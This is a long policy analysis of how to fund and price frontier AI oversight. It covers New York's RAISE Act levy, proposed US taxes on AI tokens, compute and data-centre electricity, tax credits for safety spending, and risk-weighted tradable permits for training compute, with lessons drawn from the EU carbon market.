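Critics of industry-funded regulators worry that an office will go easy on the firms that pay for it. This concern has some merit here because so few firms pay. If one of the five firms in the example withdrew from New York, each of the others would owe $5 million instead of $4 million, so the office has a reason to keep all five content.

The developers can't choose how much they pay, and they can't withhold payment while they keep operating in New York. The state's clause also has no expiry date, so they have no regular occasion to bargain. By contrast, the fees that drug companies pay to the federal Food and Drug Administration lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates targets with the industry, including targets for how fast it reviews new drugs. AI developers probably influence the office more through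 information than through payment, because they write the frameworks and carry out most of the risk assessments that the office will read. Funding the office from general taxation wouldn't change that.

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, is a bigger threat. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the original act. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that New York's and California's laws could be "prime targets".

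An executive order can't repeal a state statute on its own; that would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. Lawmakers also gave challengers less to attack by bringing the act closer to California's. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a company that complies in California already does much of what New York requires. DIGIT can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal law, if one is passed.

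Under the bill, if a court struck down part of the act, the rest would survive. This gives the levy little protection, because it can only recover the cost of administering the act's obligations, and if those were struck down there would be no cost to recover.

The argument for a single national charge gets stronger if other states copy New York. Fifty offices like the one in the example, each splitting its costs equally among five firms, would take 40 percent of the threshold firm's revenue. If they split costs in proportion to revenue instead, they would take less than 1 percent. Nobody expects fifty such offices, but even a handful would make the choice of formula important to a smaller developer.

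The remaining complaint is that the sums are tiny. A $4 million bill won't slow down a company with billions in revenue, and $20 million is a five-thousandth of the $100 billion a year that Jones called straightforward to justify. The complaint is fair when someone presents the levy as a way to pay for AI safety in general, but it seems slightly misplaced as a criticism of the levy itself, since an office that reads reports and keeps a register doesn't need billions.

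The office's workload could grow, and the levy would grow with it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the governor has raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch". A proposed successor bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would require annual outside safety audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including the well-funded start-up that the revenue test misses. The bill would impose penalties daily, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, more than twenty times the annual assessment in the example.

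## Taxes on computing power and AI tokens

New York's charge can recover only the cost of overseeing developers, but a tax can raise far more. Members of Congress proposed several taxes on AI in the summer of 2026. One of the most detailed would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that developers bill for. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the bill with two other House Democrats on 6 August. According to its entry in the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the bill also provides for a Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor.

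### How the token tax would work

A company that sells access to large AI models would pay either 2 percent of the market value of its tokens or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and from certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is higher, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) in Fortune. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said the two calculations are meant to stop companies from lowering their tax by redefining a token.

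A tax on the tokens' value already gives some protection against that. If a developer made each token twice as long and doubled its price, the total value would stay the same. The second calculation has a larger effect because it turns the token tax into a revenue tax for most companies. When a company sells its tokens at the market price, their value roughly equals its revenue, so 3 percent of revenue is more than 2 percent of the tokens' value.

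A developer owes more under the token calculation only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services and processes another $8 billion worth of tokens for free users and its own researchers. It would pay the $360 million due on its tokens rather than the $300 million due on its revenue.

That result assumes that the tax covers tokens used in-house. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes a tax on tokens "processed", but the sponsors' announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), refers to the tokens that companies "sell". If the tax covers only tokens sold, a developer could run its most capable model internally for months and owe no tax on that use.

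The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and both rise when unemployment is higher. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the official count. The rates would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, though the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that deploys one would pay the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would have to work out why the company installed the model, and they would have little evidence if it hired fewer people than it otherwise would have.

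According to PolicyRisk, the tax would start one year after the bill became law. The House has referred the bill to two committees, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

### What it could raise

If the companies that owe the tax sold $150 billion of AI services a year, they would pay $4.5 billion at a 3 percent rate. All of it would go into a trust fund for the Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, colleges and nonprofits to create jobs in areas such as child care and housing.

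If each job costs $70,000 a year, including the health cover and paid leave that the bill requires, $4.5 billion would pay for about 64,000 jobs. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people. Employing all of them would cost $119 billion, or 79 percent of the assumed sales. At its starting rate, the tax could fund a sizeable pilot programme but not a response to mass unemployment. If AI did replace workers on that scale, the rate would be higher and AI sales would presumably be much larger.

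The sum is also small next to the tax relief that technology companies already receive. Ramzanali puts federal tax breaks for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia at $75 billion in 2025, though not all of that was for AI.

Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, wants a much higher rate. It estimates that a 35 percent token tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026). If that is an annual figure, taxable AI sales would have to reach about $1.7 trillion a year, more than eleven times the base in the example above. If it is the total for the four years from 2027 to 2030, sales would have to average about $430 billion a year. Either way, a 35 percent surcharge would give customers a strong reason to avoid the tax by running open-weight models themselves, so the estimate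 is best treated as an upper limit.

### Taxing chips, electricity, training or tokens

Governments could instead tax AI at an earlier stage, before anyone sells a token. Earlier stages are easier to measure, but a tax on them is less closely connected to what the AI does.

Ramzanali lists data-centre operators and chip importers and exporters as the likely payers of a chip tax. Officials could collect the tax easily because few companies make advanced AI chips and every sale leaves an invoice. But the tax would be the same whether a chip was used to forecast the weather, used to train a dangerous model or left idle. Operators could avoid the tax by stocking up before it began, and developers could avoid it by renting chips in other countries.

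Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of use, which is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for American data centres in 2023. They use more now, so the tax would probably raise more. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe $87.6 million, a minor expense for a site that costs tens of billions of dollars to build.

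Utilities already meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen point out that separating AI from other uses is much harder. Data centres also stream films and process bank payments, and Salinas's tax would apply to all these uses. Operators could avoid the tax by building abroad or by dividing a site into units below the 1-megawatt threshold. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data-centre electricity, which may soon provide some evidence on avoidance.

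Developers would pay a tax on training compute, and the amount could be checked against records from the cloud companies that rent out computing power. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that these companies already log how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or for inference, which means running a finished model.

A developer could avoid the tax by training abroad. It could also shift computing from training to inference by training for less time and letting the finished model reason for longer over each answer. More efficient training methods would lower the tax bill without making the model less capable. If those methods spread, they would also weaken laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute, as New York's does.

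A closely related option is to tax training data. A flat charge per byte would fall heavily on medical imaging, because images take up far more space than text. Officials could instead base the tax on the bytes of data multiplied by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. If the rate were set so that the tax on a model of that size trained on 45 terabytes of text was $1 billion, the tax on a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents.

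The formula spares the cancer detector, but it is still largely a compute tax, because data multiplied by parameters is roughly proportional to training compute. It also adds a new loophole, because developers could count only the text they keep after filtering. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to about 570 gigabytes for GPT-3, a reduction that would cut the $1 billion bill by almost 99 percent.

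AI companies already bill customers by the token, so officials could start from the sellers' invoices. But one person interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* wondered how anyone could identify a token when digital things can be endlessly divided and rearranged. This is a serious problem for a tax that charges a fixed amount per token, but a smaller one for a tax that takes a percentage of the price.

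The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Customers writing in languages that need more tokens pay more for the same work, so they also pay more tax, even when the tax is a percentage of the price. Irwin and colleagues would address this by setting different rates for different families of models.

They are more concerned that sellers may misreport their tokens, since only the seller sees everything a model generates while producing an answer. Under their plan, the cloud company hosting the model would first compare the reported count with its own records. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model. As a last resort, it would inspect the model's internal workings.

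The plan is weaker when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as with Google. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined company, but that company would then audit itself. They also list models that companies host on their own computers as an unsolved problem.

### Where the money would go

Under most proposals, the revenue would go to workers, infrastructure or public ownership of AI companies. The table draws on Faivre and Cen, HedgeCo.Net, and the surveys by Osmonbekov and Leddy.

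| Proposal | Charge | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | Public-interest jobs |
| Senator Ron Wyden's draft | Tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts | Undecided, with priority for people whose livelihoods AI disrupts |
| Salinas's bill | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | One-time 50% tax, payable in shares | A public fund that would pay Americans directly or serve other purposes Congress chooses |
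| Senator Mark Kelly's roadmap | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure, environmental repair |
| Bridgewater | 35% of token sales | AI company shares for citizens |

Sanders's bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax "systemically important AI activity". The phrase resembles bank regulators' term for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. But the bill's test is size, and the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI businesses, including data centres and advanced robotics, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

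In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes putting the tax revenue in a lockbox for displaced workers and deciding how to spend it once it is clear what they need. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose a public fund to compensate the public for harms caused by AI, according to GW Today's *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?*.

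Safety research comes up mainly in arguments for a data tax, whose supporters have suggested spending part of the proceeds on alignment and on making models easier to understand. Casar's bill would fund some jobs in scientific research, so a university might use a grant to hire safety researchers, but the sponsors mention no money set aside for this. Bridgewater wants closer supervision of any company that controls more than about 5 percent of American or global AI computing capacity, and wants regulators to interview laboratory staff regularly about safety risks. HedgeCo.Net describes these as separate recommendations, not as uses for the tax.

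Faivre and Cen make the clearest case for spending the money on oversight. Monitoring and auditing require specialists, and governments struggle to compete with AI companies to hire them. A tax on the industry could provide a steady budget. It may also be easier to pass than a new regulatory law, because Congress can approve tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules limit what else such a bill can include, so Congress could probably use it to create the tax and fund an agency, but not to give the agency new powers over AI developers.

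Oversight would need only a small share of the revenue. Two percent of the example's $4.5 billion is $90 million a year, slightly more than CAISI, the federal testing center, needs for its assigned work, according to an estimate by the think tank IFP. Congress could also fund this through ordinary appropriations, so the case for a tax depends on who should pay and whether Congress would otherwise provide the money.

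### The objection to taxing an input

Economists' main objection to taxing computing power is that businesses use it to make other things. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people consume and not the inputs to production. Albrecht (2026) applies their result to AI in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*.

Suppose a publisher can translate a book with $100 of computing or $110 of human labour. It chooses computing. A 20 percent tax on computing raises that price to $120, so the publisher hires a translator instead. The translation now costs $10 more, and the government collects nothing. A tax on book sales would have raised money without changing how the publisher translates.

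The same distortion would occur wherever businesses use computing, including drug discovery, fraud detection and medical imaging. As the tax rate rises, the economic loss grows faster than the revenue, because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the rate. On the same sales, Bridgewater's 35 percent rate would raise at most about 12 times as much as Casar's 3 percent rate, but would cause about 136 times the loss.

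Albrecht also objects that legislators would struggle to define taxable computing, since a phone correcting a typing error also computes, and that data centres can move to countries with lower taxes. He expects modest revenue, quoting the economist Anton Korinek's view that a compute tax would bring in "a little bit of money". He suggests that computing may even deserve a subsidy, because a company's improvements to AI also benefit others that learn from them, though he admits that nobody knows how to design such a subsidy well. The Cato Institute (2026) also applies the argument about inputs to taxes on chips, power generation and data centres.

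The translation example changes if labour is already taxed. Suppose $15 of the translator's $110 is tax on wages. The human translation then uses only $95 of real resources, and the tax system already pushes the publisher towards the more wasteful choice. Casar's office makes this argument when it says an AI tax would help cancel the advantage companies gain by automating a job. Albrecht agrees that the current system favours machines, but would correct that bias directly before creating a new tax. Bridgewater suggests using some of the token-tax revenue to lower taxes on workers.

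The Diamond–Mirrlees result also does not rule out taxing an input whose use harms other people. Many economists support carbon taxes, which are usually taxes on fuel, an input to almost everything.

A compute tax is harder to defend on those grounds, because it taxes beneficial and dangerous computing alike. Suppose a hospital plans to spend $1 million on computing to study scans, and a frontier developer plans to spend the same amount to test a hazardous new ability. A 10 percent tax would cost each of them $100,000. If the hospital cancels its study but the developer goes ahead because it expects a large profit, the tax will have halved the amount of computing without reducing the danger.

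### Taxing only the final customer

Korinek and Lee Lockwood accept much of the objection. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, they distinguish AI services that people consume from the capital that businesses use to produce things, and favour taxing the services. A person who pays a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay the tax, but a drug company that uses the same model to search for medicines would not. Korinek sits unpaid on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

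Their larger concern is that governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Irwin and colleagues reproduce the formula that Korinek and Lockwood derived for the largest share of GDP a government could raise from taxes on labour:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, the limit falls from 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income to 18 percent when capital receives 80 percent. A consumption tax would still work in that economy, because people would still buy things even if they earned little from work. If AI systems themselves eventually controlled and accumulated resources, Korinek and Lockwood think governments might want to tax those resources too.

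Irwin and colleagues follow them in exempting business use. They would collect the tax in the customer's country, so that countries with no AI industry would also receive revenue. They judge, without having measured it, that a token tax is less risky for innovation than a tax on computing operations. Albrecht replies that a token tax with a business exemption is just an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI, which is true but hardly a reason to reject it.

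The exemption would greatly reduce revenue. If businesses bought four-fifths of the $150 billion of AI services in the earlier example, a 3 percent tax on the rest would raise $900 million instead of $4.5 billion. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would also be exempt, even though Casar wants to tax that kind of use. Most of the dangerous uses inside AI laboratories would also go untaxed.

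Two other Brookings scholars, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, are more sceptical. According to Leddy, they wrote in August 2026 that a specific tax on AI would probably do far less than its supporters hope. They would reform the taxation of capital in general, because most of the gains from AI are likely to go to owners of capital. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that slowing AI and raising money are conflicting aims. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax. This conflict matters less if the goal is to raise $90 million for inspectors, which a very low rate could do.

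### Tax relief for safety spending

The legal scholars Eyal and Arbel have proposed tax relief to encourage safety work. A government could let a developer subtract part of its safety spending from its tax bill. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed a similar credit for job training, worth 30 percent of what a company spends teaching its workers about AI. At the same rate, a developer that spent $100 million on safety would pay $30 million less in tax.

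Such a credit avoids taxing a useful input and makes safety research cheaper without slowing other work. But it does little for a company that owes no tax. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. To help such companies, the government would have to pay the credit in cash or let them use it against another charge, such as a token tax. If the credit counted against a token tax, a developer could lower its bill by spending more on safety, which none of the taxes in the table allows.

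Developers would also claim the credit for work they were going to do anyway. If a 30 percent credit led a company to raise its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million, the government would pay $33 million for $10 million of extra work. Paying only for increases over previous years would reduce the waste, but it would penalize companies that already spent heavily.

Deciding what counts as safety work is harder still, because training that makes a model safer often also makes it easier to sell. Protecting a model from thieves prevents misuse but also protects the company's most valuable property. Research into how a model reasons might reveal deception or show engineers how to make the model more capable. Developers would have good reason to describe mixed projects as safety projects, and tax inspectors have no special ability to judge the science.

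A government could limit the credit to payments that are easier to check, such as fees for independent testing or grants to outside researchers who publish their results. This limit would exclude much of the most useful work, which requires access to a developer's unreleased models and happens inside the company. It would also reward spending whether or not the research made anything safer. A developer could earn the credit by buying many routine tests, then release its model unchanged.

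## Tradable permits for training compute

Unlike a tax, tradable permits fix the total amount of computing, and the price depends on how much companies will pay for a share of it. Christoph, whom the World Economic Forum lists as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed permits for frontier AI in a short article for the Forum in February 2026. He doesn't seem to have published a longer version, so the cap, the likely price and the formula for the risk weight are still open.

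### How the scheme would work

A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of what the models might be able to do. It would cap the total compute for those runs over a set period and auction permits measured in units of compute. Each developer would need enough permits to cover its run's compute multiplied by a risk weight, which would reflect the potential for misuse and the developer's safeguards. Developers could trade permits. Auditors would check runs at random, and violators would face escalating penalties.

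A developer's bill would therefore be

risk weight × compute × permit price

Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, one permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP, and permits sell for $200,000 each. Without weights, each developer would need 1,000 permits and pay $200 million.

| Developer | Risk weight | Permits needed | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.8 | 800 | $160 million |
| Riskier | 1.5 | 1,500 | $300 million |

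The safer developer pays $140 million less than its rival, so the rival would save money by adopting any safeguard that lowers its weight to 0.8 and costs less than that. Neither New York's levy nor the proposed token tax gives developers this incentive to spend on safety.

Each error of 0.1 in a weight changes a developer's bill by $20 million. If evaluators give the riskier developer a weight of 1.5 when it should be 2.0, that developer pays $100 million too little. If they give the safer developer 1.1 instead of 0.8, it pays $60 million too much and loses more than two-fifths of its advantage.

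An error also changes how much training the cap allows. An auction of 2,300 permits would exactly cover both runs. But if the evaluators wrongly lowered the riskier developer's weight to 1.2, that developer would need only 1,200 permits, and someone else could use the remaining 300 for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a weight of 1. Even with no errors, the same 2,300 permits would allow 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training if every developer had a weight of 0.8, but only 1.5 × 10²⁷ if every weight were 1.5.

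The auction in the example would raise $460 million. Christoph wants such revenue to pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety-related public goods in countries that lack them, and mentions Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Legislators would be hard to persuade, since they could spend the money at home.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs permits before training, when there is no model to evaluate. The regulator could set a provisional weight based on the developer's previous model and correct it later. But a developer that bought 800 permits and then received a final weight of 1.5 would need another 700, and the few companies with spare permits could charge a high price, knowing that it had to buy.

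The permit market would have few sellers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that each of the few frontier developers can do a frontier training run only once or twice a year. In such a small market, a rich developer could buy permits to block a competitor. If the cap were 2,000 permits and the safer developer bought 1,700, its rival could get only 300, enough for a fifth of its planned run.

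Enforcement would be easier than in a carbon market because inspectors could check every large run instead of relying on random audits. If they checked only one run in ten, the fine for evading a $300 million bill would have to exceed $3 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average, and a smaller developer might be unable to pay it.

### What happened in the European carbon market

Christoph takes the European Union's carbon market as his model. In that market, one allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases, as Carbon Brief's *What the EU’s carbon market review means for climate action* explains. He admits the market started badly. According to the European Commission's history, officials had no reliable emissions data when it opened in 2005, so they based the caps on estimates. They also gave away almost all the allowances.

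The estimates were too high. In April 2006 several countries published their actual emissions for the previous year, and the price of an allowance fell from €30 to €11.50 in eight days, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). The price later fell below 20 cents, according to the French research institute Ifri. Companies couldn't save these early allowances for the next trading period, which began in 2008, so the surplus was worthless by the end of 2007.

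Governments used the verified data to set a lower cap for the second period. Then the 2008 financial crisis cut industrial output, and emissions fell further than planned. Companies could also use international credits covering about 1.4 billion tonnes. By January 2013 the surplus had reached 2.1 billion allowances, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2015). That was slightly more than that year's cap, which ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, puts at 2.084 billion tonnes.

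In 2013, the EU replaced national emissions caps with a single EU-wide cap and made auctions the default way to distribute allowances, but a surplus kept prices low. An allowance cost about €8 in 2015, according to a European Environment Agency text republished in Energy XPRT's *Trends and projections in the EU ETS in 2016*.

In 2019 the EU introduced a reserve that holds back allowances when too many are in circulation. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)740* (2020) shows that the surplus fell from 1.65 billion to 1.39 billion allowances that year, and that the next year's auctions were cut by nearly 35 percent. A later reform raised the yearly reduction in the cap from 2.2 percent to 4.3 percent from 2024 and 4.4 percent from 2028, according to Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. It also made one-off cuts of 90 million and 27 million allowances. By July 2026 an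 allowance cost about €79.

Christoph puts the fall in emissions covered by the EU carbon market at roughly 47 percent. The European Commission (2025) gives a more recent figure of 50 percent since 2005 for power, heat and industry, and says the market has raised about €248 billion at auction. Covered emissions fell by another 1.3 percent in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*.

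The market caused only part of that 50 percent fall. Emissions had already dropped 24 percent by 2015, when allowances were too cheap to justify expensive cuts. The economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans attributed a reduction of about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 to the market, which is a respectable result given such low prices.

The slow pace is the more worrying part of this history for AI. Christoph thinks governments have two or three years to establish a framework for frontier AI. The European market's pilot phase alone lasted three years, and the reserve arrived 14 years after the market opened.

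European officials could also see that they had issued too many allowances, because companies reported their emissions every year. Officials could discover an excess of compute permits in the same way, but annual reports would not show that they had set a developer's risk weight too low.

Pressure to loosen the cap continued even after the market started working. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the cap's yearly decline to about 3.7 percent from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036, and giving steel and cement makers free permits until 2038 instead of 2034. Italy, Poland and other critics had complained that the market made industry less competitive, according to Reuters' *EU Softens Carbon Market to Ease Pressure on Industry* (2026). In November Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described the EU as weakening the reform. AI developers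 would also argue that a cap made them less competitive with foreign rivals, probably with more success, since governments also see AI as a matter of national security.

### Does training compute track danger?

Compute is easy to count, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add that officials can detect its use and deny it to particular users. It is also related to capability, because a larger training run usually produces a more capable model when the methods are similar.

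Regulators already use training compute to decide which models need attention. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, less direct than a model's capabilities, which are also an imperfect proxy. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* still counts compute thresholds among the best tools for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny.

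Both judgments can be right, because some errors are acceptable in screening but not in pricing. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer runs some tests and continues. A permit system would charge that developer for every unit of compute, and charge nothing for a dangerous model trained just below the threshold.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that it falls by a factor of about six each year, though the uncertainty is wide and some estimates are higher. The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would fall at three possible rates.

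| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁶ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 12 months |

If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, then at the middle rate, a company could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁷ FLOP model without a permit 15 months from now. To prevent this, the regulator would have to lower the threshold by 83 percent a year, and it would soon be regulating universities and small companies. It would also have to lower the cap by 83 percent a year, or developers would get more capability from the same number of permits. The EU's emissions cap, by comparison, falls by 4.3 percent a year.

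A factory that burns less fuel does less damage. But if a developer learns to train the same model with a sixth of the compute, it needs only a sixth of the permits, even though the model is just as dangerous.

A high permit price could even speed up the move to more efficient training methods. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that American limits on chip exports pushed Chinese developers towards such methods. They credit one of them, DeepSeek, with matching frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Permits would put similar but milder pressure on all developers.

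Developers could also avoid permits by breaking up their work to stay under the threshold, as Christoph concedes. A developer could divide a 10²⁷ FLOP run into 11 stages of about 9 × 10²⁵ each, saving the model at the end of one stage and resuming training in the next, perhaps through a different subsidiary. Adding up all the compute that went into a model would close that loophole. It would be harder to deal with a developer that trains several specialised models separately and combines them in one product.

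Copying is even harder to count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives it some of the large model's abilities with far less compute. If the large model took 10²⁷ FLOP and the copy took 10²⁵, the copy would need 10 permits instead of 1,000 at a weight of 1, or none if permits were required only above a threshold of 10²⁶. The regulator could add the large model's compute to the copy's total, but the copier may be a different company, in another country, that never disclosed where its training data came from.

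Training compute also doesn't measure how much a company uses the finished model. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At OpenAI's reported 2.5 billion prompts a day, that comes to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, close to the size of the largest training runs. A permit for training would cost the same whether the developer ran one copy of the model or a hundred thousand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether thresholds should count the compute that developers use after the main training run.

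A permit system could cover each company's total compute for the year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests a similar approach to regulation in general, in which rules apply to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain level. Permits for the yearly total would remove companies' incentive to split training runs, and would cover the compute spent on using models as well as training them. They would not address copying by other companies or the falling cost of a given capability, and a company with a popular homework helper would need permits for the compute behind every answer.

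### What the risk weight has to measure

The risk weight is supposed to correct for all this, but that leaves the hardest measurement to the evaluators. Permits would price risk correctly if the number each developer needed were proportional to the expected harm from its run. For that, the weight has to be

w = k × H / C

where H is the expected harm, C is the compute and k is a constant that is the same for everyone. The number of permits is w × C, which then equals k × H. Compute cancels out, so a regulator with correct weights could charge for the expected harm directly, without counting any FLOP.

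When the weights are wrong, a developer's charge can be far above or below the expected harm from its run. Suppose the two runs in the earlier example have expected harms of $50 million and $500 million. Their weights should differ by a factor of ten, but the assigned weights, 0.8 and 1.5, differ by less than a factor of two. The safer developer would pay $3.20 for each dollar of expected harm, and the riskier one would pay 60 cents.

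Evaluators would also come under pressure, even if their tests were more reliable than they are now. In the example, moving from 1.5 to 0.8 is worth $140 million to the riskier developer, whether it improves its safeguards or prepares its model for the test. So developers shouldn't choose or pay their own evaluators. Credit-rating agencies were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

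Trading in compute itself won't supply the missing estimate, because a chip costs the same to rent whatever model it trains. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated derivatives exchanges have announced competing products for the compute market. These contracts could help protect a developer against a rise in the price of computing.

Christoph compares his weights to those in bank regulation, where officials face the same problems of measurement, gaming and enforcement. Under the first international capital rules, agreed in 1988, a bank had to hold capital worth 8 percent of its weighted assets. It needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of business loans, which had a weight of 100 percent, and $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, which had a weight of 50 percent. American regulators later gave top-rated mortgage securities a weight of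 20 percent, which made them attractive to banks in the years before 2008.

The comparison supports Christoph in one respect, since regulators kept risk weights after the crisis and tried to improve them. But a bank's capital stays in the bank and absorbs losses when borrowers default. The developer pays its $300 million to the regulator at auction, so it has less money left to compensate victims if the model later causes $1 billion of damage.

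The European pilot phase is the best evidence for Christoph's view that a flawed price is better than none. Its price signal failed, but it established emissions monitoring and produced the data used to set the next cap. A disappointing first round of compute permits could likewise leave regulators with a register of large training runs and experienced auditors.

But they could get both without trading. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes requiring developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, report on their security and share the results of safety tests. Only companies that accepted this oversight could train potentially risky models. With so few runs each year, officials could examine each one and demand specific safeguards, without turning their judgment into a number such as 0.8.

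Trading is most useful when thousands of companies have different costs that officials can't know. In a field this small, permits would add only a limit on total training compute and some revenue to what licensing provides. The limit might be valuable to a government that wanted to slow the whole field down. Christoph sees permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses, but the other layers would provide most of the safety.

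### A permit scheme for efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade scheme, published a month before Christoph's article, is instead meant to reduce AI companies' energy use and enable smaller companies to compete. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computing would damage research, so their permits cover only inference, and a dangerous training run would not need one.

Companies above a certain level of computing would receive free allowances each year, measured in units of power. Bornstein and Bedi worry that companies would move abroad if they had to buy them. The regulator would calculate each company's allowance as

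A = O × B × C

Here O is the amount of computing the company does, B is a benchmark for the power each FLOP should need, and C is an adjustment that the regulator could lower for a company that uses dirty energy or has broken the rules.

Suppose two companies each receive 100 allowances based on how much computing they do. The more efficient company needs only 80, so it sells 20 to the other, which needs 120. Companies could also save spare allowances for later years, and those that exceeded their allowances would face harsh penalties.

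Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that the scheme reduces computing. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP loses x^(−k) from imperfect performance, where k describes how quickly more computing improves performance. The company also pays a price of a for each FLOP, so its best choice is to use (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP. If an allowance for each FLOP has a market price of b, the best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k at 1 and both a and b at 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.

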